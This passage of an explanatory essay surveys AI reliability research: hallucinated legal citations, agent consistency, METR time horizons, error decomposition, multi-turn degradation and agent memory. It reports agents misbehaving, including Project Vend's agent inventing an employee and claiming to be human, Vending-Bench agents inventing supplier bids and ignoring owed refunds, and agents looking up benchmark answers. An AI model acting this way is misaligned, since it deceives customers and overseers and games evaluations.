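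The number of new court cases has also begun to fall. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, a drop of 19% from the first quarter to the third. The count for the first seven or eight weeks of the fourth quarter is 117, which will probably rise because the quarter isn't over and some decisions take time to reach Charlotin. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. If more people used AI over those months, as seems likely, the error rate per filing fell faster than the number of cases did.

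Charlotin concludes that hallucinated citations are not a major problem. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* seems to support this with a figure, from an earlier count, of one documented incident for every 41,000 American court cases filed since January 2023. Clio, which sells software to law firms, concedes that the figure leaves out every error that nobody caught. The denominator also includes cases in which nobody used AI, so the figure doesn't measure the risk for a lawyer who does.

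The lawyers themselves have not always learned from their errors. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who learned he had cited a made-up precedent and promised it wouldn't happen again. According to a justice of the state's supreme court, he then cited nonexistent cases "at the end of the very next sentence". The feedback he received was prompt and clear, and he had good reason to care about it. He presumably knew by then that AI could invent cases but still didn't check, so his second error was closer to carelessness than to the kind of ignorance that practice corrects.

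### Errors that look like knowledge

Learning more real cases can make a model less likely to invent one, and better scoring can train it to leave a gap when it has no case to cite. Search tools also help by letting a model look up cases it hasn't learned. But Kalai and colleagues warn that if a search finds nothing useful, the usual scoring still rewards a guess. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that legal research tools with built-in search still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

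A harder problem arises when a model is confident and wrong. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court that said in February that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or misstatements of law. Hicks describes research in which even the strongest models cited real cases but sometimes relied on decisions that a court had set aside, conceded points their client didn't need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. A free lookup tool can show whether a case exists, but someone has to read the case to find out whether it supports the argument, and only a lawyer who knows the client can tell whether a concession was unwise.

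Some of the recent fall in court cases may therefore reflect a shift to errors that judges are less likely to notice. A penalty for wrong answers wouldn't remove these errors if the model assigns 95% confidence to its misreading, because answering would still have the higher expected score at any confidence threshold below 95%. Training would have to correct the misreading or lower the model's confidence in it, and that requires someone to recognize the error and mark it as wrong. Examiners can easily check a birthday, but checking a legal argument takes an expert's time, and experts may disagree about the answer.

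## Agents that fail a task they have already solved

An AI agent can handle a request correctly and then get it wrong when given the same request, database and rules, which would be odd in a trained clerk. Researchers can observe this by giving an agent the same task many times, such as changing an airline booking, and counting its errors. A booking change is easier to check than a legal argument because a program can compare the airline's database with the correct result.

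An agent with fixed weights and no saved notes is as likely to fail a task after solving it once as it was before, whereas a clerk who has worked out how to change a booking usually remembers how.

### Two agents that are right 80% of the time

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails the same tasks every time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this with a score they call outcome consistency:

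outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the agent's success rate on a task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. If an airline agent approved the same valid refund request three times out of five, that task would score 0.04.

Suppose two agents repeatedly attempt the same ten tasks, and both are right 80% of the time. The steady agent always solves the same eight tasks and fails the other two, so its consistency is 1. The erratic agent solves each task 80% of the time, so its consistency is (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36. The erratic agent's chance of solving a given task five times in a row is 0.8⁵, or 33%.

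An employer can spend an afternoon finding the two tasks the steady agent always fails, then give them to a person. The erratic agent might fail any task, so the employer can't reassign its failures in advance and has to check all of its work. But its failures are easier to fix, because a second attempt at a failed task will succeed 80% of the time, while the steady agent will fail its two tasks however often someone reruns them.

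### Two years of releases

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code, and people typically get more than 90% of them right. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

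Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, introduced faults such as timeouts into a fifth of the agent's tool calls, and changed the format of dates and field names. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Another language model checked the records for rule violations, such as changing a booking without the customer's consent.

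The models became much more accurate over the two years, but other qualities improved unevenly:

| Quality | Change over two years |
|---|---|
| Calibration | Clear improvement |
| Following rules | Clear improvement in the newest models |
| Coping with faults and changed formats | Already near the maximum for most models |
| Coping with reworded instructions | Modest improvement, with large differences between models |
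| Telling its own successes from its failures | Better on τ-bench, flat or worse on GAIA |
| Consistency | Little improvement |

An agent's calibration is separate from its ability to tell its successes from its failures. If an agent gives every invoice 80% confidence and gets eight out of ten right, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which two to check. To measure how well an agent tells successes from failures, the researchers pair random successes with random failures and count how often the success had the higher confidence. Random guessing would score 0.5. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which lists the study's results, the most accurate of the 15 agents solved 80% of its tasks but scored only 0.54 on this measure.

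That is a problem for anyone who hopes to involve a person only when an agent is unsure. Rule violations also remain a concern in bookkeeping, because wrong charges and refunds were the most common type in every model.

Outcome consistency on the tracker ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. With five attempts, a task can score only 1, 0.36 or 0.04, so a score of 0.87 means that the agent had mixed results on between 14% and 20% of tasks, while 0.55 means mixed results on between 47% and 70%. Using only five attempts also tends to overstate consistency. The erratic agent above would score about 0.49 on average instead of 0.36, because it would happen to succeed all five times on a third of its tasks.

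The four most accurate agents also have the four highest scores for outcome consistency, which fits poorly with the claim that consistency has barely changed. One reason for the mismatch is that Rabanser and colleagues average outcome consistency with two other measures: whether an agent takes similar steps each time and whether it uses similar amounts of time and money. Agents tended to choose the same types of action on each attempt but in a different order. That may matter to an auditor, but probably not to a passenger who ends up on the right flight. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can do a task in more ways.

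An early version of the study made agents look less consistent than they were because, according to Princeton, its formula gave a score of 0 to any task with mixed results, even four successes out of five. The team corrected the formula after four readers reported the mistake. It also found that agents could look up GAIA's answers, for instance on websites that host copies of the benchmark, and blocked the routes it found. After fixing both problems and adding newer models, the team still found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors, although they were more accurate.

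Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks are a narrow sample of real work, and that they ran each one with a single scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools), so another scaffold might give different results. They check for broken rules with a language model, which can itself be wrong, and their choice of measures is partly subjective. Where a model allowed it, they turned off the deliberate randomness in its choice of words, leaving only variation from sources such as rounding differences on busy servers. Agents in normal use may therefore be less consistent than the ones tested. With only 26 airline tasks, a change on one or two can look like a trend.

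### Would a good enough agent be reliable anyway?

Until agents are perfect, two with the same accuracy can differ in consistency as much as the steady and erratic agents do. In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues address the objection that developers need only make agents more capable, because an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent. They accept this for a perfect agent, but point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder ones.

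The answer is correct but incomplete, because even an imperfect agent must be consistent if its accuracy is high enough. An agent with average accuracy A can't have an outcome consistency below (2A − 1)². That minimum is 0.36 at 80% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%. So the dispute is about how soon agents will get close to 99% accuracy on the work people give them.

The best evidence that this is happening quickly comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organization times skilled people on software tasks, has agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates an agent's success to how long each task takes a person:

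chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is called the 50% time horizon. It measures how hard a task the agent can do, not how long the agent works. The formula for other success rates, given in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), follows from the same curve:

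80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

In March 2025, the best public models had a 50% horizon of about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 the horizon had reached as much as 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks and was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR describes the trends at 50% and 80% as very similar, so the tasks that models complete four times out of five have been getting longer at about the same pace.

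The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% one. For example, if β were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of just under 7 hours and a 99% horizon of about 16 minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

The same curve shows how much more reliably a better model can do the same task. With β at 1, a model with a one-hour horizon completes a one-hour task half the time and has a 3% chance of completing it five times in a row. A model with a 27-hour horizon completes that task 96% of the time and has an 83% chance of five in a row. METR's first paper on these horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributed their growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. This explanation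 is hard to reconcile with the view that gains in capability do little for reliability.

However, METR's tasks are tidier than office work because they are self-contained and a program can usually score the result. METR's horizons also depend on estimates of how long people take to do the tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% however the human times were handled. The horizons themselves were less certain. If the human times were off by as much as two people usually differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

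Evidence from messier work is less encouraging. METR also tried tasks that call for judgment, and its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

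*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. Its comparisons imply that in September, tasks that models completed 80% of the time would have taken a person only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam compares these times with an extrapolated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That estimate must be too high, since METR's measurements in November reached only 27 hours at a 50% success rate. But even an 80% horizon of 7 hours would be more than thirty times as long as the 12 minutes at OpenAI.

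One reply Naam considers is that some real tasks are impossible. If more than a fifth of tasks were impossible at every length, no agent could succeed on 80% of them, so there would be no 80% horizon to measure. But an employer's workload also contains impossible and badly explained tasks, and a person would usually come back and ask about them.

### What using an agent does not change

METR's time horizons grow from one model release to the next, but not while customers use a given release. An agent that completes a task 80% of the time in its first week will still complete it 80% of the time in its fiftieth, after thousands of attempts, unless someone changes its instructions, notes, tools or model. An office's error rate over a year would therefore probably drop (or rise) at each new release and stay flat in between.

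Employers also tend to use a better agent for harder work. Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* (February 2026) that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. A firm that then moves from ten-minute tasks to half-hour tasks may see the same error rate as before even though the agent has improved, and each failure will spoil a larger piece of work.

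### Consistent errors and variable errors

To choose a remedy, it helps to know how much of an agent's error resembles the steady agent's and how much the erratic agent's. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split errors into these two parts with a standard piece of statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far an agent's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. If a task can only pass or fail and the agent passes with probability p, the error is 1 − p, of which bias contributes (1 − p)² and variance contributes p(1 − p). The erratic agent's total error of 0.20 is 0.04 from bias and 0.16 from variance, so variance accounts for 80% of its error and none of the steady agent's.

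For pass-or-fail tasks, the variable share is the chance that the agent succeeds if you pick one of its failures at random and run that task again.

By this measure, the best agents in the Princeton study were much closer to steady than erratic. The tracker's accuracy and consistency figures imply that when one of the four most accurate agents failed a task, another attempt at it succeeded only about 20% to 30% of the time. METR reported a similar pattern for GPT-5, which had a time horizon of a little over two hours. Of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it solved the mixed tasks half the time, two-thirds of its failures were on tasks it never solved.

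Hägele and colleagues studied how the split changes as models and tasks grow. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks, and questions about AI safety. In most experiments, they collected at least 30 answers to each question.

The variable share of the error rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This could be because harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts still had a much larger variable share, although both groups were right about equally often.

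Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. As model size increased, the variable share of the remaining errors fell on easy questions but stayed the same or grew on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate toy experiment, the researchers trained models of different sizes to imitate a step-by-step mathematical procedure. The consistent part of the error shrank faster with size than the variable part did.

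Hägele and colleagues conclude that when very capable systems fail at hard tasks, the failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This goes further than the evidence. An assistant that reads every British date month-first makes a consistent error without pursuing any goal, so the share of a model's errors that is consistent doesn't show whether its goals are safe or bad. The researchers note that their tasks had clear right answers, and they worry that consistent errors could come to dominate where developers reward the wrong thing in training.

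The result also describes the share of errors that are variable, not the number of errors. If a model's consistent errors fall from 10% to 2% and its variable errors fall from 10% to 6%, the model has become much better, but the variable share has risen from half to three-quarters. The study didn't investigate why longer attempts vary more, and all its models are at least a year old.

Even when the variable share is large, trying again may not help. A model that picks a different wrong answer to a multiple-choice question each time adds to the variance without ever being right. Failures like these, which look different every time but happen on the same tasks, could explain why AI errors seem random to Schneier and Sanders.

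### Which errors resemble slips

Variable errors more closely resemble human slips. The agent fails one attempt at a task that its other attempts show it can do, much as a bookkeeper who knows a figure can still mistype it. Consistent errors are more like mistakes. The toy experiment's result resembles that of Prümper and colleagues' office study, where expertise reduced knowledge errors but not other kinds, although making a model larger is not the same as giving it more practice.

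The agents' confidence ratings were often a poor guide to which attempts had failed, so a firm shouldn't count on an agent to catch its own slips the way an experienced clerk does. The firm needs a separate check, such as a program that compares the ledger with the supplier's statement.

Repeating the work is the other remedy for variable errors. If the erratic agent does a task five times and the firm keeps the majority answer, that answer is right 94% of the time instead of 80%. Hägele and colleagues tried a version of this with o4-mini by averaging up to 32 answers to each science question. The variable part of the error shrank in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the consistent part didn't change.

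Voting can make consistent errors worse. If an agent gets a task right only 20% of the time and gives the same wrong answer on the other attempts, a majority vote of five is right 6% of the time. Agreement among the attempts may also convince a supervisor that the answer is correct. Fixing these errors requires a change to the system, such as a clearer instruction, a better tool or a new release. Until a change works, a person should do the task.

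A firm can find out which remedy it needs by running a failed task another ten or twenty times from the same starting point. Agents are easier to study than people in this respect, because a bookkeeper can't forget an invoice and process it again. The reruns require a copy of the files and database as they were before the attempt. Voting is similarly limited to work that can be repeated before anything takes effect. An agent can draft a ledger entry five times before the firm posts one, but it can't send a customer five refunds and then choose among them.

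## Agents that carry their own errors through a long task

If an agent closes a month's accounts in a hundred steps, an error in step 12 stays in the ledger and in the agent's context for the remaining 88. A new bookkeeper would probably be surer of the job by the afternoon than in the morning. A model might also improve as it works, or its early errors might lead to more.

### How small errors add up

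Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and a single error spoils the task. Its chance of completing t steps is then

chance of success = p^t

At 99% per step, the agent completes 100 steps about 37% of the time. The length of task it can complete half the time is

ln 0.5 ÷ ln p

This comes to 69 steps for an agent that gets 99% of steps right and 693 for one that gets 99.9% right. On a test of single steps, the second agent would look less than one percentage point better, yet it can handle tasks ten times as long. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this arithmetic to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress seem to be slowing when it isn't.

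The formula doesn't account for agents correcting their own errors. If an agent errs on 1% of steps but finds and fixes nine in ten of those errors, it completes a 100-step task about 90% of the time instead of 37%. The formula also applies only if the error rate stays constant throughout the task, which Sinha and colleagues tested.

### When a model reads its own wrong answers

To test execution separately from planning, the researchers gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. Each turn, they gave the model one word, and it had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

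The researchers first tested open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one error in more than half of its runs.

The models also became less accurate from turn to turn. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was already wrong. The decline therefore came from new errors rather than old ones carried forward.

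Two possible causes were the growing length of the context and the wrong answers in it. To tell them apart, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what share would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Some models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even when every earlier answer was correct, so length did some harm. But the models also made more errors as the researchers inserted more wrong answers, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suggest it arises because models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a page of wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum. Patel benefited from the same tendency when he rewrote one paragraph and the model's next suggestions improved.

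Larger models coped better with long tasks. Those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 if the earlier answers were correct, but they still got worse when the earlier answers were wrong. Writing out reasoning before each answer worked better than increasing model size. Qwen3 models that did this stayed accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong, perhaps because they worked out each turn without referring back to those answers.

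Deleting older turns helped the models that didn't reason, but only because this task needs nothing from earlier turns except the latest total. When told to recheck their earlier work, the Gemma3 models improved at first but ran out of context sooner, while the Qwen3 reasoning models often made mistakes in the checking itself. Voting among several answers helped only slightly.

The researchers also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could add at most six. With reasoning, the limit was 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2,176 for GPT-5. By the formula above, GPT-5 made about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps.

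Because adding numbers is far simpler than office work, Sinha and colleagues also read records of failed attempts at more realistic tasks. They judged that something like self-conditioning was involved in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on simulated household chores. These estimates are rough, since an agent may repeat a useless search simply because it has found no better option.

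The models in this study are now more than a year old, and length alone has become less of a problem. Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on an OpenAI test of finding particular passages in texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens. That test doesn't measure how well a model performs when the text contains its own errors.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

A model can also start to go wrong because the user hasn't yet told it everything. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces. The instructions covered six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and solving math problems. Another model played a user who revealed at most one piece per turn. In one problem, the user first asks only how long before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then explains in later turns that Jay makes 20 snowballs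 an hour, wants 60, and loses two to melting every 15 minutes.

Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores were 39% lower on average when models received the instruction in pieces over a conversation than when they received it all at once. Splitting the instruction lost little information, since models given all the pieces in one list kept 95% of their full-instruction score.

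The models mainly became less reliable. Laban and Hayashi ran each conversation ten times and compared a model's good runs (its 90th percentile) with its bad ones (its 10th). The good runs scored 16% lower than with full instructions, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. A model could often still do the task, but its success on any given attempt was much less predictable.

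The models tended to give a complete answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then keep that answer after they received the missing facts. The two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others, and reasoning models' replies were a third longer, which left more room for assumptions. This seems to conflict with Sinha and colleagues' result, but there the models were adding numbers and had everything they needed on each turn. In these conversations, a model has to recognize that something is missing and later abandon an answer it has already given.

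Repeating the instructions recovered only part of the loss. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 93 when it got the full instructions at once and 59 when they came in pieces. Repeating all the earlier pieces on every turn raised the score to 65, and restating everything in one final message raised it to 77. The earlier attempts were still in the context and apparently lowered the score. A user whose conversation has gone wrong would probably do better to start a new one and paste in all the details.

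Laban and Hayashi think real conversations go worse than their simulations, which always ended with all the necessary information revealed. But a real user can tell the model that its answer is wrong, while the simulated user mainly supplied the next piece of information.

Work from 2026 suggests that the problem persists but that training can reduce it. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) write in *Found in Conversation* that even frontier models still do worse when information arrives gradually. They trained small open models to respond to an instruction given in pieces as if they had received it whole, and the models then reached 92% to 100% of their full-instruction performance. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the models can do the task but misread what users want. Their remedy also reduced the drop in performance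 substantially.

OpenAI says that its earlier models sometimes treated a user's steering message as a new goal and lost track of the original request, and that GPT-6 Astra takes in new requirements without doing so. OpenAI is describing its own product, but the fault is much the same as the one the researchers found.

### A shop in an office

For about a month in 2025, Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and answered customers on Slack. Staff from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, did the physical work. The shop's full history was too long for the agent's context, so Claudius kept notes.

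The shop lost money, and Anthropic wrote that it would not hire the agent. In December, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reported a second phase that used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The table combines errors from both phases.

| Error | After someone objected | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Gave staff discounts, though nearly all customers were staff | Announced an end to discount codes, then offered them again within days | Better instructions, and customers who asked less often |
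| Charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a fridge where it was free | Kept the price | Not reported |
| Sold metal cubes for less than they cost | Not reported | A tool showing what each item had cost, and required price checks |
| Invented an Andon Labs employee called Sarah | Threatened to find another restocking service, then claimed to be human | Stopped without a known cause |
| Prepared to sign an illegal contract on the future price of onions | Canceled the plan | A colleague who knew the law |
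| Offered a staff member $10 an hour to guard the shop | Withdrew the offer | A colleague who objected |
| Announced that a staff member had become the shop's chief executive | Not reported | Overseers who took back control |

The agent usually dropped a plan when someone objected to it. Discounts were harder to stop because each customer who asked for one recreated the situation. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree. If so, the tendency was in the weights, and an objection in an old Slack message did little to counter it. A human manager might also give in to a persistent colleague, but Anthropic compared the agent only with its expectations of a human manager, not with a person running the same fridge.

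The episode with Sarah lasted overnight. The agent wrote that it had signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' address, and the next morning it promised to wear a blue blazer while delivering products. It returned to normal after its notes recorded a meeting in which Anthropic's security team explained its behavior as an April Fool's joke. That meeting never took place, so the agent had recovered by adding another false belief to its records.

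By the end of the second phase, the shop had few loss-making weeks and had opened branches in New York and London. Anthropic had changed the model, the instructions and the tools, so the improvement can't be credited to any one of them. According to Anthropic, one of the most effective changes was requiring the agent to research prices and delivery times before it made an offer. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates became longer but more realistic.

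Supervision by another AI agent worked less well. Anthropic appointed a second agent as chief executive, and discounts fell by about 80%. But the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. The two agents also sometimes exchanged messages all night about "eternal transcendence". Both ran on the same underlying model, so they shared many blind spots, as KataGo and its practice opponent did.

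Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of larger businesses. In San Francisco, it gave an agent $100,000 and a three-year lease to run a store. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported errors in employees' schedules and large unnecessary orders in the first two weeks. The human staff work for Andon Labs and have guaranteed pay, according to Fortune (2026), so they can't lose their wages if the agent makes a bad decision.

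At a café in Stockholm, another agent ordered 120 eggs although the kitchen had no stove. According to Andon Labs' account, quoted in Willison (2026), the agent suggested a high-speed oven when the baristas objected, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Each objection ruled out one plan but didn't teach the agent enough about kitchens to prevent the next bad one.

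### A simulated year of vending

Andon Labs also runs simulated shops, where it can give many models the same job. In Vending-Bench 2, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, dealing with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refund requests. One run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs.

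Scores have risen quickly. Futurism reports just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro and just over $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182. Progress was uneven, though, and Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) called that model a step back in performance.

There is little human data for comparison. Epoch AI cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, more than five times Opus 5's average. That figure reflects what good play could achieve, not the result of a new manager's first year. IntuitionLabs gives a human baseline of $844 on the original, simpler Vending-Bench.

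A higher balance doesn't necessarily mean fewer errors, either. In a version where agents compete, Opus 5 invented supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Not paying a refund leaves the balance higher, even though a customer would consider it an error. Conduct has also worsened between releases. Andon Labs found no deception by Opus 4.8 but described the next model, in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), as a step back toward its less honest predecessors.

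### Agents that repair their errors

Even so, these simulated years are evidence that early errors don't have to ruin a long task. An agent could hardly multiply its money twentyfold over thousands of messages if each error made the next one more likely.

METR's time-horizon measurements suggest the same. If each step of a 27-hour software task took a person one minute, the task would have 1,620 steps. To succeed in half its attempts, an agent could leave only about one fatal error uncorrected in every 2,300 steps. It could achieve that rate by rarely making errors or by fixing most of them, and METR attributes the growth in time horizons to both.

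Agents can correct their errors more easily in programming because a failed test or an error message shows that something is wrong, often within seconds. Customers had no reason to complain about the shop agent's unwise discounts, but the agent got a similar signal about its losses once its inventory tool displayed what each item had cost.

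## Agents that keep notes on past mistakes

An agent that corrects an error during a task loses the lesson when the session ends unless the agent or someone else writes it down.

A written note can prevent a mistake completely. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) describes a software project with two login systems, where the team had approved only one and nothing in the code showed which. In a small test, agents without a note chose the wrong system every time, and agents that could read a note from an earlier session never did. The results were the same for a frontier model and a much smaller one, because neither could have worked out the missing fact by reasoning.

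If a clerk tells an agent that a certain British supplier writes dates with the day first, that is a similar lesson. Working out the rule from its own errors is much harder for the agent.

### From an error to a lesson

To learn from a wrong ledger entry without a clerk's help, the agent has to complete six steps:

1. Record what it did with the invoice.
2. Judge whether the entry was right.
3. Work out what went wrong and write a lesson.
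4. Store the lesson.
5. Retrieve it when a similar invoice arrives.
6. Follow it.

If any step fails, the agent will probably repeat the error. If each step worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole loop would work 53% of the time.

An agent can easily record what it did, but without an answer key it has difficulty judging whether it was right. If it enters an invoice date as 4 March instead of 3 April, the date is still valid and no error message appears. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) examines agents that grade their own work and store the grades. If an agent gives a wrong solution a good grade, it may later reuse that solution as a precedent. *Hippo* (2026) points out that an agent can learn a false lesson even from a correct result, because it can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. For example, an agent that wrongly assumes a supplier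 puts the month first would still read 05/05/2026 correctly, which would seem to confirm the assumption.

Agents also misidentify causes. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) traced agents' lessons back to the failures behind them. One agent was on the wrong category page of a website but took the filters there as proof that it had reached the right one. Stronger models generally made fewer such errors.

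A lesson an agent records can be correct but too broad. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) compared agents with and without particular lessons, and found that many lessons helped with similar tasks but did harm in situations just outside those they fitted. For example, "Read dates day-first" would help an agent read a British supplier's invoices but make it misread American ones. Broad lessons did more harm than specific ones, and narrowing a harmful lesson could preserve its benefit.

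As an agent accumulates notes, new ones can displace useful old ones or compete with them, making the agent worse at tasks it used to handle, according to *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026). An agent may also retrieve the right note and not follow it, as Anthropic warns users of Claude Code.

### From Reflexion to playbooks

Reflexion, which Noah Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023, popularized a loop in which an agent attempts a task, gets feedback, writes a short reflection on what went wrong and tries the same task again. On one set of Python programming problems, Reflexion raised GPT-4's success rate from 80% to 91%. On another set, it lowered the rate from 80% to 77%. The agent checked its programs with tests it had written, and faulty programs passed those tests more often on the second set.

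Results on real software are also modest. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026), agents retried real Python bugs after 181 failed attempts. Every form of memory seemed to help a little, but none raised the success rate by a statistically significant amount. A written lesson showed no advantage over the raw transcript of the failure.

An agent's notes need to help with new tasks as well as those it has already done. *ReasoningBank* (2025) extracts general strategies from successes and failures and saves them for later tasks. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), or ACE, maintains a structured playbook and updates it piece by piece.

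*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these methods on 20 new text games with hidden rules. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to a promotion and hard work doesn't, so a model can't rely on what it already knows. Agents played each game for five or ten rounds. The table shows average scores across three models, where 100 is the reference score for good play.

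| What the agent carried into the next round | Average score | Change from early to late rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33.0 | −1.6 |
| Workflows from successful rounds | 34.6 | +0.8 |
| ReasoningBank's strategies | 39.3 | +6.7 |
| Reflexion's lessons | 41.2 | +10.0 |
| An evolving set of instructions (EvoTest) | 43.7 | +6.2 |
| The full record of earlier rounds | 44.5 | +11.4 |

Agents that carried nothing over didn't improve, so the gains in the other rows probably came from experience. The simplest method did best on both measures. Li and colleagues suggest that summaries can entrench an early misunderstanding, whereas a full record keeps the evidence against it. In a game about making gems, one EvoTest agent tried a single combination of valuable gems and failed. By the fifth round, its instructions included a rule against ever trying a whole class of combinations, most of them untested.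 It scored 83 out of a possible 791 points in that round.

Researchers have since worked on how agents manage their notes. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) lets an agent revise its method of note-taking. This approach reached a higher accuracy than ACE on its training tasks with 4.8 times fewer practice attempts. In *AutoMem* (2026), a second model reviewed whole games and improved how the playing agent used its files. Scores in three long games rose two- to fourfold, although the playing agent's model weights did not change.

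*Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) tests whether an agent stops repeating its mistakes. The agent retried 185 tasks it had previously got wrong, three times each. It succeeded all three times on 9.7% of the tasks without lessons and on 18.9% with them. Even with lessons, it failed at least once on about four in five tasks.

### How a stored error spreads

Notes can also make an agent worse than it would be with no new experience. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three agents. One answered questions about hospital records, one predicted a path for a self-driving car, and one identified attacks on computer networks. Each started with 100 or 180 worked examples. For every new task, the software retrieved the most similar past cases and showed them to the agent. The researchers varied which of the agent's attempts the software saved.

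| What the software saved | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 17% | 41% | 60% |
| Every attempt | 13% | 32% | 60% |
| Attempts that a language model approved | 31% | 37% | 61% |
| Only attempts that matched the right answer closely enough | 39% | 51% | 63% |
| The same, minus records that later led to poor results | 43% | 52% | 68% |

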